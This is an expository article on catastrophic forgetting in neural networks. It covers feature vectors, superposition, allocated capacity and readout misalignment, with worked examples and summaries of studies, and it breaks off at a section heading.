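# How neural networks keep or lose learned features when trained on a second task

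## Features, readouts and learning a second task

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the sudden loss of an ability that an artificial neural network had learned, when training continues on new material. The network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the final output closer to the right answer. The network uses the same weights for everything it can do, so a step that improves one answer can make another worse.

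Researchers in the 1980s knew that new training would do some damage to old knowledge, and McCloskey and Cohen (1989) showed how much. In one experiment, described in French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 4+1 and 1+7, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right.

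People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more slowly than neural networks do. Barnes and Underwood (1959) had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of this experiment on a network, it lost the first pairs abruptly.

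Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with networks that had to recognise items they had studied one after another. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones, and sometimes made it worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that started with memories already in place, but none solved either problem.

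French explained forgetting by the way a network spreads each item over many of its internal units. The patterns for different items overlap, so a change made for one item disturbs the others. He tested this idea with a training rule that strengthened the most active units for each item and weakened the rest, so that items shared fewer units. Forgetting dropped considerably, as long as the network did not have too many items to learn. According to later work that French reviews, networks with such sparse patterns generalised less well to new examples. Much of the recent work on features returns to the idea of overlap, with better tools for identifying what overlaps.

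### Task A, then task B

In the simplest experiment, a network trains on task A until it performs well, and the experimenter tests it on A. The network then trains on task B, without any of A's examples, and the experimenter tests it on A again. The drop in the network's own accuracy on A between the two tests is its output forgetting.

A useful comparison is a network of the same kind trained on both tasks at once. If that network does well on both, some setting of the weights works for both A and B, and the problem with training in sequence is that nothing in B's data keeps the weights near such a setting.

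How bad the forgetting looks depends a good deal on what the test demands. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings:

- In **task-incremental learning**, the network always has the information about which task it faces. Someone who learns the piano and then the violin is in this position, since there is never any doubt about which instrument is in hand. The network can therefore have a separate output head for each task, that is, a separate final set of weights that turns the last layer's activity into an answer.
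- In **domain-incremental learning**, the problem stays the same and the circumstances change, as when a driver who learned in sunshine has to learn to drive in snow. The possible answers are the same throughout, and the network gets no label for the circumstances.
- In **class-incremental learning**, the list of possible answers grows. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, later learns to tell cows from horses, and must then be able to tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two in the same stretch of training. One head covers all the classes.

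Van de Ven and colleagues tested all three settings on the same sequence of training data. They divided the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. In the task-incremental version, the network was told which pair each digit came from. In the domain-incremental version, it only had to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In the class-incremental version, it had to identify the digit. The figures below are final accuracies averaged over all five pairs, including the pair the network was trained on last.

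| Setting | Training in sequence, no countermeasures | Training on everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% |

In the middle column, the class-incremental figure is almost exactly 20%, the score of a network that classifies the last two digits perfectly and always gets the other eight wrong. If accuracy on the last pair is close to 100%, the four earlier pairs average about 50% in the domain-incremental row, which is chance level for two choices, and about 80% in the task-incremental row.

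So nearly the same network, trained on the same images in the same order, can appear to have lost everything or rather little. One reason is the output heads. When each task has its own head, training on B does not change the head for A, so any loss on A must come from changes in the layers underneath. When the tasks share a head, training on B changes that head too, and a low score on A could come from the head or from the layers underneath. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which, so one also needs a description of what the layers underneath contain.

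### Features as directions

Take one layer and one input, say a photograph of a banana. The layer responds with a list of numbers, one for each of its neurons. This list is the layer's activation, and it can be thought of as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network carries out, usually assumes that such a point is a sum of simpler parts. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, carry the assumption over to forgetting and write it as

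a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Here x is the input and a(x) is the activation. Each term belongs to one feature, which is a pattern in the input that the layer encodes, such as yellowness or a curved outline. The feature activation fᵢ(x) is a number that measures how strongly the pattern is present in x. The layer encodes the feature in the direction and length of the feature vector φᵢ, which is the same for every input until training changes the weights.

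Suppose there are two neurons, and the feature vector for "yellow" is (2, 0) and the one for "curved" is (0, 1). If the banana is yellow to degree 3 and curved to degree 1, the activation is 3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, 1).

Later layers receive only the pair (6, 1) and have to get the information back out. A readout r does this by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. The readout (½, 0) returns 3, the right value for yellow, and the readout (0, 1) returns 1, the right value for curved. In general, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, a linear readout for feature i returns a signal plus cross-talk:

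rᵢ · a = fᵢ (rᵢ · φᵢ) + the sum of fⱼ (rᵢ · φⱼ) over all other features j

The dot stands for the inner product, which is zero when two vectors are at right angles. A perfect readout has an inner product of 1 with its own feature vector and 0 with every other feature vector. Real networks rarely need a perfect readout, because an output head typically combines many features into one answer, and a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its exact value.

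In the banana example, each feature has its own neuron, but the formula does not require this. If both feature vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both yellowness and curvature. The two vectors are still at right angles, so a readout rotated the same way recovers both values exactly. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features therefore does not prove that the feature vectors overlap.

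A feature is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions without firmly committing to any. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, "any property that people can understand", excludes patterns that a network may have found but people have not. The third, which they prefer, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features in advance, whereas researchers have to estimate the features of a trained network.

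### More features than dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two feature vectors at right angles. If it encodes three features, their vectors can be spaced 120 degrees apart, but then no two are at right angles. Encoding more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Some of the feature vectors must then overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero.

Shi and colleagues consider the case of this arrangement where each arrow has length 1 and also serves as the readout for its own feature. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, its readout returns 1 and the other two return −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves exactly the right values. The readouts become inaccurate when features occur together. If two features are present with value 1, their readouts return only ½ each. If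 all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one that contains none of the features.

Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

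A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large layer could therefore in principle hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. If they do carry over, a network trained on task A already has many features with overlapping directions when training on task B begins. A score called allocated capacity measures this overlap by how far a feature has a direction to itself.

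### An assumption, and an exception to it

Everything in the last two sections depends on the assumption that features in trained networks correspond to directions and that their contributions add up. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. One reason to believe it is that much of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so the next layer can pick out a feature encoded along a direction in a single step. A well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language models, also supports it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

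The assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction has a known exception. Engels and co-authors (2024) found features in language models that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week. The days form a cycle, so placing them along a straight line would put two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends. Masip and colleagues acknowledge the exception but keep the assumption because evidence from many other settings supports it. They also assume that it continues to hold while a network learns one task after another, though they concede that a feature whose encoding has become very weak might no longer be linear.

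### Gone, or misread?

Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found an early hint that a network can retain more than its answers show. They retrained networks that seemed to have completely forgotten their first set of items and measured how long relearning took. It was often very quick, so something useful must have survived in the weights. Later studies found cases in which networks lost more of what they had learned.

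Two networks can fail on the banana in the same way for different reasons. If training on B shrinks the feature vector for yellow from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the activation for the banana becomes (0, 1). An equally curved object with no yellow in it has the same activation, so no later computation on this layer can recover the colour. If training instead swaps the two directions, so that yellow becomes (0, 2) and curved becomes (1, 0), the activation becomes (1, 6), and the old readout for yellow returns ½ instead of 3. The network again gets yellow things wrong, but the readout (0, ½) would still return exactly 3.

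A drop in accuracy on A can mean that the feature is gone, or that the network still encodes it but the readout fails to extract it. To test this, an experimenter can freeze the network after training on B, feed it examples from A, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict A's labels from the activations of one layer. If the probe succeeds where the network's own output fails, the layer still encodes the information and the old readout fails to extract it. If the probe also fails, the information is either gone or, as Shi and colleagues warn, present in a form that no linear readout can extract.

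## Overlap and fading, the two ways an encoding weakens

Training on task B can erase a feature by shrinking its vector to zero, but most changes are less drastic. Masip and colleagues describe every change to a feature vector as a rotation combined with a change in length. If a vector rotates toward another feature's vector, their overlap grows, and activations containing one feature start to resemble activations containing the other. If a vector gets shorter, the feature contributes less to the activation when it is present, which they call fading. The gradient from a second task can cause both overlap and fading. Weight decay, a common training rule that pulls all weights toward zero, can cause fading by itself.

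### Allocated capacity

Allocated capacity combines the effects of overlap and fading in one number. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ · φ₁)² + (φᵢ · φ₂)² + … + (φᵢ · φₙ)²]

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. If φᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector, the other terms are all zero and the capacity Cᵢ is 1. Every overlap adds a positive term and lowers Cᵢ. If φᵢ has length zero, the fraction is 0/0, and Cᵢ is set to 0 by convention.

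Elhage and colleagues introduced this score and called it "dimensionality". They divided a vector's squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors onto its direction. Multiplying the top and bottom by the vector's squared length gives the fraction above. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, called the score capacity and proved that the capacities of all the features in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions. A feature's capacity can therefore be thought of as its share of a dimension. Three equal-length vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of ⅔ each, which adds up to 2. Two equal-length vectors pointing in opposite directions have ½ each.

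Now take two feature vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Their inner product is 0.5, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If training halves φ₁, its inner product with itself drops to 0.25, and so does its inner product with φ₂. C₁ is then 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5, while C₂ rises to 1/(1 + 0.0625), or about 0.94. For any two vectors with lengths a and b and an angle θ between them, the formula simplifies to

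C₁ = a² / (a² + b² cos²θ)

| Lengths of φ₁ and φ₂ | Angle | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 60° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ½ and 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 2 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| any, except zero | 90° | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the length of φ₂ reduces the first feature's capacity as much as halving the length of φ₁, because the lengths affect capacity only through their ratio. As Masip and colleagues point out, a feature can therefore lose capacity without changing, when a feature that overlaps with it grows stronger. Fading reduces capacity only when features overlap. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the lengths drop out of the formula, so a vector can shrink to a thousandth of its length and keep a capacity of 1.

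The capacities in the table add up to 1.6, 1.14, 1.44, 1.44 and 2, so total capacity is not fixed. When two features' vectors turn toward each other, both features lose capacity, and no other feature has to gain any.

Both overlap and fading can lower capacity. To separate them, Masip and colleagues rescale all feature vectors to length 1 before computing the score. Only overlap can lower this normalised capacity, and they track fading through the vectors' original lengths. In the third row of the table, the normalised capacity of both features is still 0.8, and the only change is that φ₁ is half its old length.

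### How a network divides its capacity

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide capacity among features in a toy network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features and has fewer neurons than features. For independent inputs, a feature with capacity C whose vector has squared length n adds 2n²(1/C − 1) to the expected error through interference. A feature with a capacity of 1 adds nothing, one at 0.8 adds 0.5n², and one at 0.5 adds 2n². In this model, capacity accounts for all the damage from interference, which is a good argument for using it.

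In the best arrangement, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and features share dimensions only if the inputs are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their toy networks. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, the results agreed well with the calculation.

"Important" here means useful for reducing the current training error. When a network trains only on task B, that error does not measure how useful a feature is for task A. The best arrangement for B may therefore give A's features no capacity, although training may not reach that arrangement.

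### What a low score costs

Outside that toy model, the meaning of the score depends on how later layers read the feature. Scherlis and colleagues showed that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature's true value and the output of a readout with weights φᵢ. In the 60-degree example, this readout returns f₁ + 0.5f₂, so 80% of its variance comes from the right feature and 20% from the wrong one.

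A linear readout can recover a feature perfectly even when the feature's vector overlaps with another. Masip and colleagues write that perfect recovery is possible only if the vector is at right angles to all the others, so that its capacity is 1, but this is not true in general. In the 60-degree example, the readout r = (1, −0.58) has an inner product of 1 with φ₁ and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with φ₂. It returns f₁ exactly, whatever the value of f₂, even though C₁ is only 0.8.

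Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear recovery requires a feature's vector to be at right angles, or nearly so, to the *readouts* of the other features, but not to their feature vectors. In their example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet the readouts recover both values perfectly. They also construct arrangements in which linear recovery works even though many feature vectors are strongly correlated with one another, as are many readouts.

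The exact readout is more sensitive to error because it is longer than the feature vector it reads. The length of (1, −0.58) is about 1.15. If each neuron carries some independent random error, the error in the readout grows in proportion to this length, so it is about 15% larger than it would be for two vectors at right angles. This error can also stand for anything else in the activation that the readout was not built to cancel, such as small contributions from other features. For two vectors, the exact readout of the first has length 1/(a sin θ), where a is the length of φ₁. When a = 1, the readout's length is 2 at 30 degrees and almost 6 at 10 degrees. If φ₁ also shrinks to half its length, each of these numbers doubles.

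So a readout can limit interference from other features or amplification of noise, but reducing one tends to increase the other. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses this trade-off for layers with many features. Allocated capacity does not measure the amplification of noise. A feature vector of length 0.1 at right angles to all the others has the maximum capacity of 1, but its exact readout has length 10, so any noise in the layer comes out ten times larger. This fading is harmless if there is no noise, since a later layer can multiply by ten, but with noise it can ruin the feature while the capacity stays at 1. It therefore makes sense to report lengths alongside capacities, as Masip and colleagues do.

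### When no exact readout exists

The tilted readout isolates φ₁ only if φ₁ is not a linear combination of the other feature vectors. It fails for the three arrows at 120 degrees because a readout for the first arrow would have to be at right angles to the other two, which span the plane, and only the zero vector is at right angles to everything in the plane. Whenever a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, at least some of its feature vectors are linear combinations of others. Two vectors at 60 degrees in a plane overlap without being in superposition, and a score of 0.8 harms them much less than it would harm a feature that no linear readout can isolate.

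Scherlis and colleagues offer a second definition of capacity that reflects the difference. They first stretch and rotate the activation space until the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions, and then measure squared lengths. They suspected, but had not checked, that this gives the squared correlation for the *best* linear readout, and it does follow from the standard formula for least-squares regression. By this definition, the two vectors at 60 degrees score 1 each, and halving one changes neither score. The three arrows score ⅔ each, as before, but if one is halved, its score drops to ⅓ and the others rise to ⅚. Without noise, then, fading does real damage if the feature vector is a combination of others; otherwise, a better readout can undo the effect.

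This also limits another claim by Masip and colleagues, that later layers cannot recover lost capacity, because they can when the vectors remain linearly independent. Even when the vectors are dependent and no linear readout can recover the features, a non-linear computation may do so provided few features are present at once, as the ReLU did for the three arrows.

Garg and colleagues calculated how this affects the width a layer needs. Suppose a layer has to encode m features, of which at most k are present in any input. A non-linear method can recover them exactly from a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k). Linear readouts with a small guaranteed error need a number that grows almost as fast as k². So when ten features are present at once instead of one, a layer with linear readouts may need close to a hundred times as many neurons. But that guarantee covers even the worst possible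 combination of features. Vompa showed that for any particular combination, a number proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. Linear readouts can therefore work well on most inputs even in a crowded layer, but make large errors on a few.

The capacity formula has no term for how often features occur together. It also squares every inner product, so a feature scores ½ whether its partner's vector is opposite or identical. A network with ReLUs can separate two opposite vectors, like the pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, as long as the features do not occur together. If the vectors are identical, no readout can determine which feature is present.

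### Overlap that helps

Overlap can even improve a readout. Suppose everything in the training data is as curved as it is yellow, so f₁ and f₂ are always equal. Let both features have the same vector, with a squared length of ½. Reading the activation with that vector returns ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals both f₁ and f₂ on this data, even though each feature has a capacity of only 0.5.

Real features are rarely so tightly linked, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a milder version of the effect in text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection, after removing very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each stretch of text. They then trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these records. The words themselves are the features, so the researchers knew what the network was supposed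 to encode. Words that occur together ended up with similar vectors. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the matching months, and the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

This arrangement was most common when the compressed layer was very narrow or when training used weight decay, because sharing directions takes less total vector length than giving each word its own direction. The earlier toy models mostly used independent features, for which interference is just noise.

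This kind of sharing is a risk for a network that goes on to a second task, because it depends on the features occurring together. Prieto and colleagues note that when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data, the interference no longer lines up with the signal. In the banana example, a yellow object with straight sides gives a reading of ½f₁ for both features, so the network underestimates how yellow it is and also represents it as partly curved. These errors occur even though the vectors and capacities have not changed.

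### From overlapping patterns to overlapping features

The overlap that French tried to reduce in the 1990s was the overlap between the patterns that two *items* produce across a network's internal units. This is related to the overlap between feature vectors, but it has two possible sources. By the formula for an activation as a sum of features, the inner product of the activations for two inputs x and y is

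a(x) · a(y) = the sum of fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) (φᵢ · φⱼ) over all pairs of features i and j

The terms in which i and j are the same feature come from features the two inputs share. A banana and a lemon produce overlapping patterns because both are yellow, even if all the feature vectors are at right angles to each other. The terms in which i and j differ come from overlapping feature vectors, and they can link inputs that share no features.

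French's remedy of letting each item use fewer units reduces both kinds of terms, which may partly explain why networks with very sparse patterns generalised less well. What a network has learned about bananas can help it with lemons only if the two share something. Feature vectors let us ask the narrower question of whether overlap between *different* features makes a network forget them.

### Fifty known features

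Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied this question in a network whose 50 features they had chosen. Each example contained only a few of these features, with random strengths between 0 and 1. One network with fixed random weights turned the 50 strengths into a signal of 2,000 numbers. Another fixed network assigned each example to one of 25 classes.

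The network received only the signal and had to predict the class. Its encoder compressed the signal into nine units in one configuration and five in another. Both sizes were smaller than the number of features in a single task, so superposition was unavoidable. The tasks had no features in common. The network learned the tasks one after another with replay, so every training step mixed stored examples of old tasks with examples of the new one.

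To find the vector for a feature, Wasilewski and colleagues fed the network a signal that contained this feature alone and recorded the encoder's output. They repeated this throughout training and computed two quantities:

- **Strength**, R, is the length of the feature's vector.
- **Superposition**, S, is the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction.

Allocated capacity combines these two quantities as C = R²/(R² + S). In the 60-degree example, R is 1 and S is 0.25, so C is again 0.8.

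Superposition was higher when features were sparser, as expected from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. It dipped each time a new task began, then recovered and kept rising. Strong features often had a lot of overlap, and their vectors were more stable than those of weak features. Part of the rise in superposition may reflect longer vectors, since S would quadruple if every vector doubled in length without changing direction.

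Wasilewski and colleagues then looked for an equation that uses a feature's current strength, its superposition and the time since the network was first exposed to it to predict how fast its strength changes. They used a method called SINDy, which starts with a large list of possible terms and keeps only the few needed to fit the data. Their list contained all products of the three quantities up to degree 10, for a total of 286 terms including the constant.

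According to the fitted equation, features that were weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. For strong features, overlap mattered much less, and in some cases more overlap went with slightly better retention. Overlapped features were most vulnerable soon after the network first learned them, and their strength later stabilized. Wasilewski and colleagues conclude that overlap alone does not determine forgetting, and that a strong feature can survive in a layer where many features overlap.

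Features that are both weak and heavily overlapped have the lowest capacity, C. If they also shrink fastest, their capacity drops further, so a feature that starts to fade in a crowded part of the layer could keep fading. However, the equation treats R and S separately, so it does not show whether capacity alone would predict the losses just as well.

The pattern is plausible, but the equation behind it is shaky. Wasilewski and colleagues report that the method picked different terms in different runs, but that the main pattern survived: overlap hurt weak features, and the effect faded with strength and time. However, polynomials of such high degree are least reliable at the edges of the data, including where strength is very low and superposition is very high. The researchers also did not vary strength and overlap independently, so the equation describes which features lost strength but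 does not prove that overlap was the cause.

They also measured how many directions the network devoted to a whole task. They placed the vectors for a task's features side by side in a matrix and computed its effective rank from its singular values, which describe how far the vectors spread in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an effective rank of 2. If one of them shrinks to half its length, the effective rank falls to about 1.89, although both features' allocated capacities stay at 1. Effective rank therefore reflects some of the fading that allocated capacity does not.

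Tasks with sparser features had a higher effective rank, even though their features overlapped more. This is possible because ten vectors in a five-dimensional layer have to overlap but can still spread evenly over all five dimensions. Effective rank dipped slightly at the start of each new task, as superposition did. It was about the same for tasks the network had trained on and tasks it had not yet trained on, so a high or stable effective rank does not show that a network has learned or remembered a task.

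The experiment's design also limits how far its results generalize. All features were equally sparse, whereas in real data some are common and others very rare. No two tasks shared a feature, although real tasks usually share many. Replay kept showing the network old features while it learned new ones, so the results show which features weaken despite some rehearsal. Without replay, the losses could be larger or follow a different pattern.

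The most important limit is how Wasilewski and colleagues measured forgetting. They measured retention as the change in a vector's length and did not link it to accuracy on the old tasks. A network may still classify well with shorter vectors if the classifier adjusts. Length also doesn't reflect direction, so a feature vector that turned by 90 degrees without getting shorter would count as fully retained, even though a readout fitted to its old direction could no longer detect the feature.

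## Readout misalignment, where the encoding survives but is misread

Capacity and length describe only the encoding, so we can't use them to tell whether a feature vector has rotated away from its readout. To describe this failure, we need a quantity that also involves the readout.

Suppose the output head for task A computes a score by taking the inner product of its weights w with the activation. Because the activation is a sum of feature vectors, the score is a sum too:

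w · a(x) = γ₁f₁(x) + γ₂f₂(x) + … + γₙfₙ(x), with γᵢ = w · φᵢ

The readout-feature alignment, γᵢ, is the weight of feature i in the score. If γᵢ is 3, the score rises by 3 when the feature's activation rises by 1. If γᵢ is negative, the score falls as the activation rises, and if it is zero, the feature has no effect on the score. Readout misalignment is a change in γᵢ for an old task's readout after later training.

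Masip and colleagues, who introduced this use of γ, write that such a change means the readout can no longer read the feature as it used to. This is true, but accuracy may not fall. If every γ doubles, every score doubles, and the class with the highest score usually stays the same. Changes in two γs can also cancel out if the two features always occur together. But if every γ stays the same, so do the scores, no matter how far the feature vectors have moved.

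A change in γᵢ also does not show how the feature vector φᵢ changed. If φᵢ starts parallel to w, either halving its length or turning it by 60 degrees cuts γᵢ in half. One has to measure the length of φᵢ to tell fading from rotation.

With separate heads, w stays fixed and every change in γ comes from the feature vectors. A shared head changes too, as do the weights between one hidden layer and the next, and the change in γ then has three parts:

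Δγᵢ = w · Δφᵢ + Δw · φᵢ + Δw · Δφᵢ

These parts can cancel. If the feature vectors and the readout rotate together, γ stays the same and nothing goes wrong.

### Three constructed cases

For the two feature vectors at 60 degrees from the discussion of capacity, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the readout (1, −0.58) recovers the first feature's value, f₁, exactly. If training on B rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5), their lengths and the angle between them stay the same, so each still has a capacity of 0.8. But the old readout now returns −0.58f₁ − 1.15f₂, in which f₁ has the wrong sign and f₂ has the larger weight. Rotating the readout by 90 degrees as well, to (0.58, 1), recovers f₁ exactly. The rotated readout has the same length as the old one, so it amplifies noise by the same amount.

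A feature can also become easier to read and still cause errors. Suppose task A is to tell bananas from lemons, and its head computes 4 × curved − yellow, with a positive score meaning "banana". If the vectors for yellow and curved are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the readout is (−½, 4). A banana with a yellow value of 3 and a curved value of 1 scores 4 − 3 = 1. Now training on B doubles the vector for yellow to (4, 0). The layer encodes yellow better, since the same amount of noise distorts it half as much. But the old readout now gives 4 − 6 = −2, so the network classifies the banana as a lemon.

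The readout (−¼, 4) would repair this completely. The classifier fails because yellow's γ changed relative to curved's. If both vectors had doubled, the score would have been 2 and the answer would still have been right, although doubling would have caused an error in a task that requires an exact number.

In the last case, which is worse, task A needs the difference f₁ − f₂, and the layer encodes the features as opposite vectors on one line, φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = −1. With w = 1, the readout returns f₁ − f₂. After training on B, both vectors point the same way, φ₁ = φ₂ = 1, and the activation is f₁ + f₂. Both lengths are still 1, and both capacities are still ½, because capacity doesn't depend on the sign of an inner product. Of these measures, only γ₂ changes, from 1 × −1 = −1 to 1.

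Changing the readout can't repair this, because no readout can separate two features with identical vectors. A linear readout can return only multiples of f₁ + f₂. If the two features have equal variance, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference, so the best linear estimate of the difference is no better than always guessing its average.

Training on B switches the layer from encoding only the difference between the features to encoding only their sum. The layer has lost nothing in terms of capacity, but capacity does not measure which combinations of features a readout can recover. I will call this kind of change repacking, after a phrase used by Masip and colleagues.

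Masip and colleagues write that the old task becomes unrecoverable once the inner product of two formerly opposed vectors turns positive. This is slightly overstated, since it is true on a line but not in a layer with spare dimensions. Two vectors of length 1 at 60 degrees in a plane have an inner product of 0.5, yet the readout (1, −1.73) returns f₁ − f₂ exactly. This readout amplifies noise more, because it has length 2, whereas the opposite vectors needed one of length 1. Masip and colleagues observed both rescaling and repacking in toy networks trained on tasks that share features.

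### When a new readout can repair the damage

The three cases follow from one condition. Let φᵢ′ be the feature vectors after training on B. A new readout w′ gives exactly the old scores on all inputs if

w′ · φᵢ′ = γᵢ for every feature i that occurs in task A,

where γᵢ is the *old* alignment. That is one equation per feature, with one unknown per neuron. If the new feature vectors are linearly independent, the equations always have a solution. If the layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, there are more equations than unknowns, and a solution exists only if the vectors have moved in a compatible way.

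One change that preserves the encoding is an invertible linear map applied to the whole layer, such as a rotation or a uniform stretch. A new linear readout can undo the map and then apply the old readout. Repacking cannot be corrected this way, because no linear map can flip one of two opposite vectors on a line and leave the other unchanged.

By the same condition, a new readout cannot always repair rescaling either. For example, three arrows of equal length at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so the three γs of any readout do too. If the first arrow doubles in length, the γs of any new readout must satisfy γ₁/2 + γ₂ + γ₃ = 0. The old γs satisfy this only if γ₁ was zero, which means the old score did not depend on the first feature. In a crowded layer, changing only the length of an arrow can therefore permanently change what a linear readout can compute.

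Masip and colleagues state that realigning the readouts recovers the loss if each feature keeps *full* capacity, meaning a score of 1. This is correct, at least without noise, because features with full capacity are at right angles and therefore linearly independent. *Unchanged* capacity is not enough, as the repacked features show.

### Measuring misalignment in a trained network

Researchers can compare how well different readouts work on the same activations without knowing the trained network's feature vectors. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues did this in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) with a four-layer convolutional image classifier. They trained it first on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then on ten further tasks in sequence. Each further task had its own output head and used ten classes from the related dataset CIFAR-100. They ran the procedure five times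 with classes assigned to tasks at random, so that the result would not depend on similarities between particular tasks.

One study trained new readouts (linear probes) for all the tasks after the network learned each task. It counted any loss of accuracy that remained with a new readout as true forgetting, and the gap in accuracy between the new and original readouts as misalignment. As the network learned more tasks, accuracy fell rapidly with the original readouts but much less with the new ones, so most of the loss was misalignment.

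Anthes and colleagues then tested how much of the misalignment came from simple movements of the whole layer. They used Procrustes alignment, which compares the activations for the same images at two times. It finds the shift, rotation and single scaling factor that bring the later points closest to the earlier ones, without changing the shape of the cloud of points. Feeding the realigned activations into the original readout closed about half of the gap between the original and new readouts.

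So about half of the misalignment resembled the first constructed case, in which everything rotates together. The other half must involve changes of shape that a linear readout can still handle, such as one feature vector growing while others stay the same. That second half may be an overestimate, because the new readouts were trained on task A's labels and could also use features that the original readout did not use or that the network learned only later.

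A new linear readout might do well on a task even if the network had retained nothing specific to it, because features from earlier tasks can help with a task the network has never seen. To check this, Anthes and colleagues tested new readouts before the network trained on each task. Accuracy jumped once the network learned the task, and it stayed above its level before that training as the network learned later tasks. Transfer therefore explains some of the new readouts' success but not all of it. Other researchers argue that probes of this kind still understate how much the network loses.

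Networks with a wider final hidden layer showed less misalignment, less change of shape and less true forgetting, even though they had initially learned each task about equally well. A wider layer gives new features more room to change without disturbing old ones, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a test that allows more kinds of change than Procrustes alignment but does not train a new readout on the labels. They trained a ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on task A and then on a second task. Then they fitted a general linear map from the new activations for task A's images to the old ones, and applied a linear probe fitted before the second task to the mapped activations. Because they fitted the map by least squares, the probe's output is the best linear estimate of its old scores. It cannot improve on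 those scores by finding new features that happen to predict the labels.

The map restored most of the lost accuracy, but recovery was incomplete after ordinary training, so part of the damage was more than a linear change. Recovery was also incomplete for two of the three methods tested for preventing forgetting. The exception was Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in γ fairly directly by training the network to keep the old heads' outputs on the new task's images unchanged. A simple non-linear map did not do noticeably better than the linear one, so there was little sign that information had survived in a non-linear form.

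Filus and colleagues also sorted individual features by what had happened to them. They estimated the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature could remain active, reappear after the linear map, or be detectable only by a newly trained classifier. They found no completely lost features, but a feature counted as lost only if the classifier never detected it correctly, so this result rules out very little.

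### A rotation, but not a rigid one

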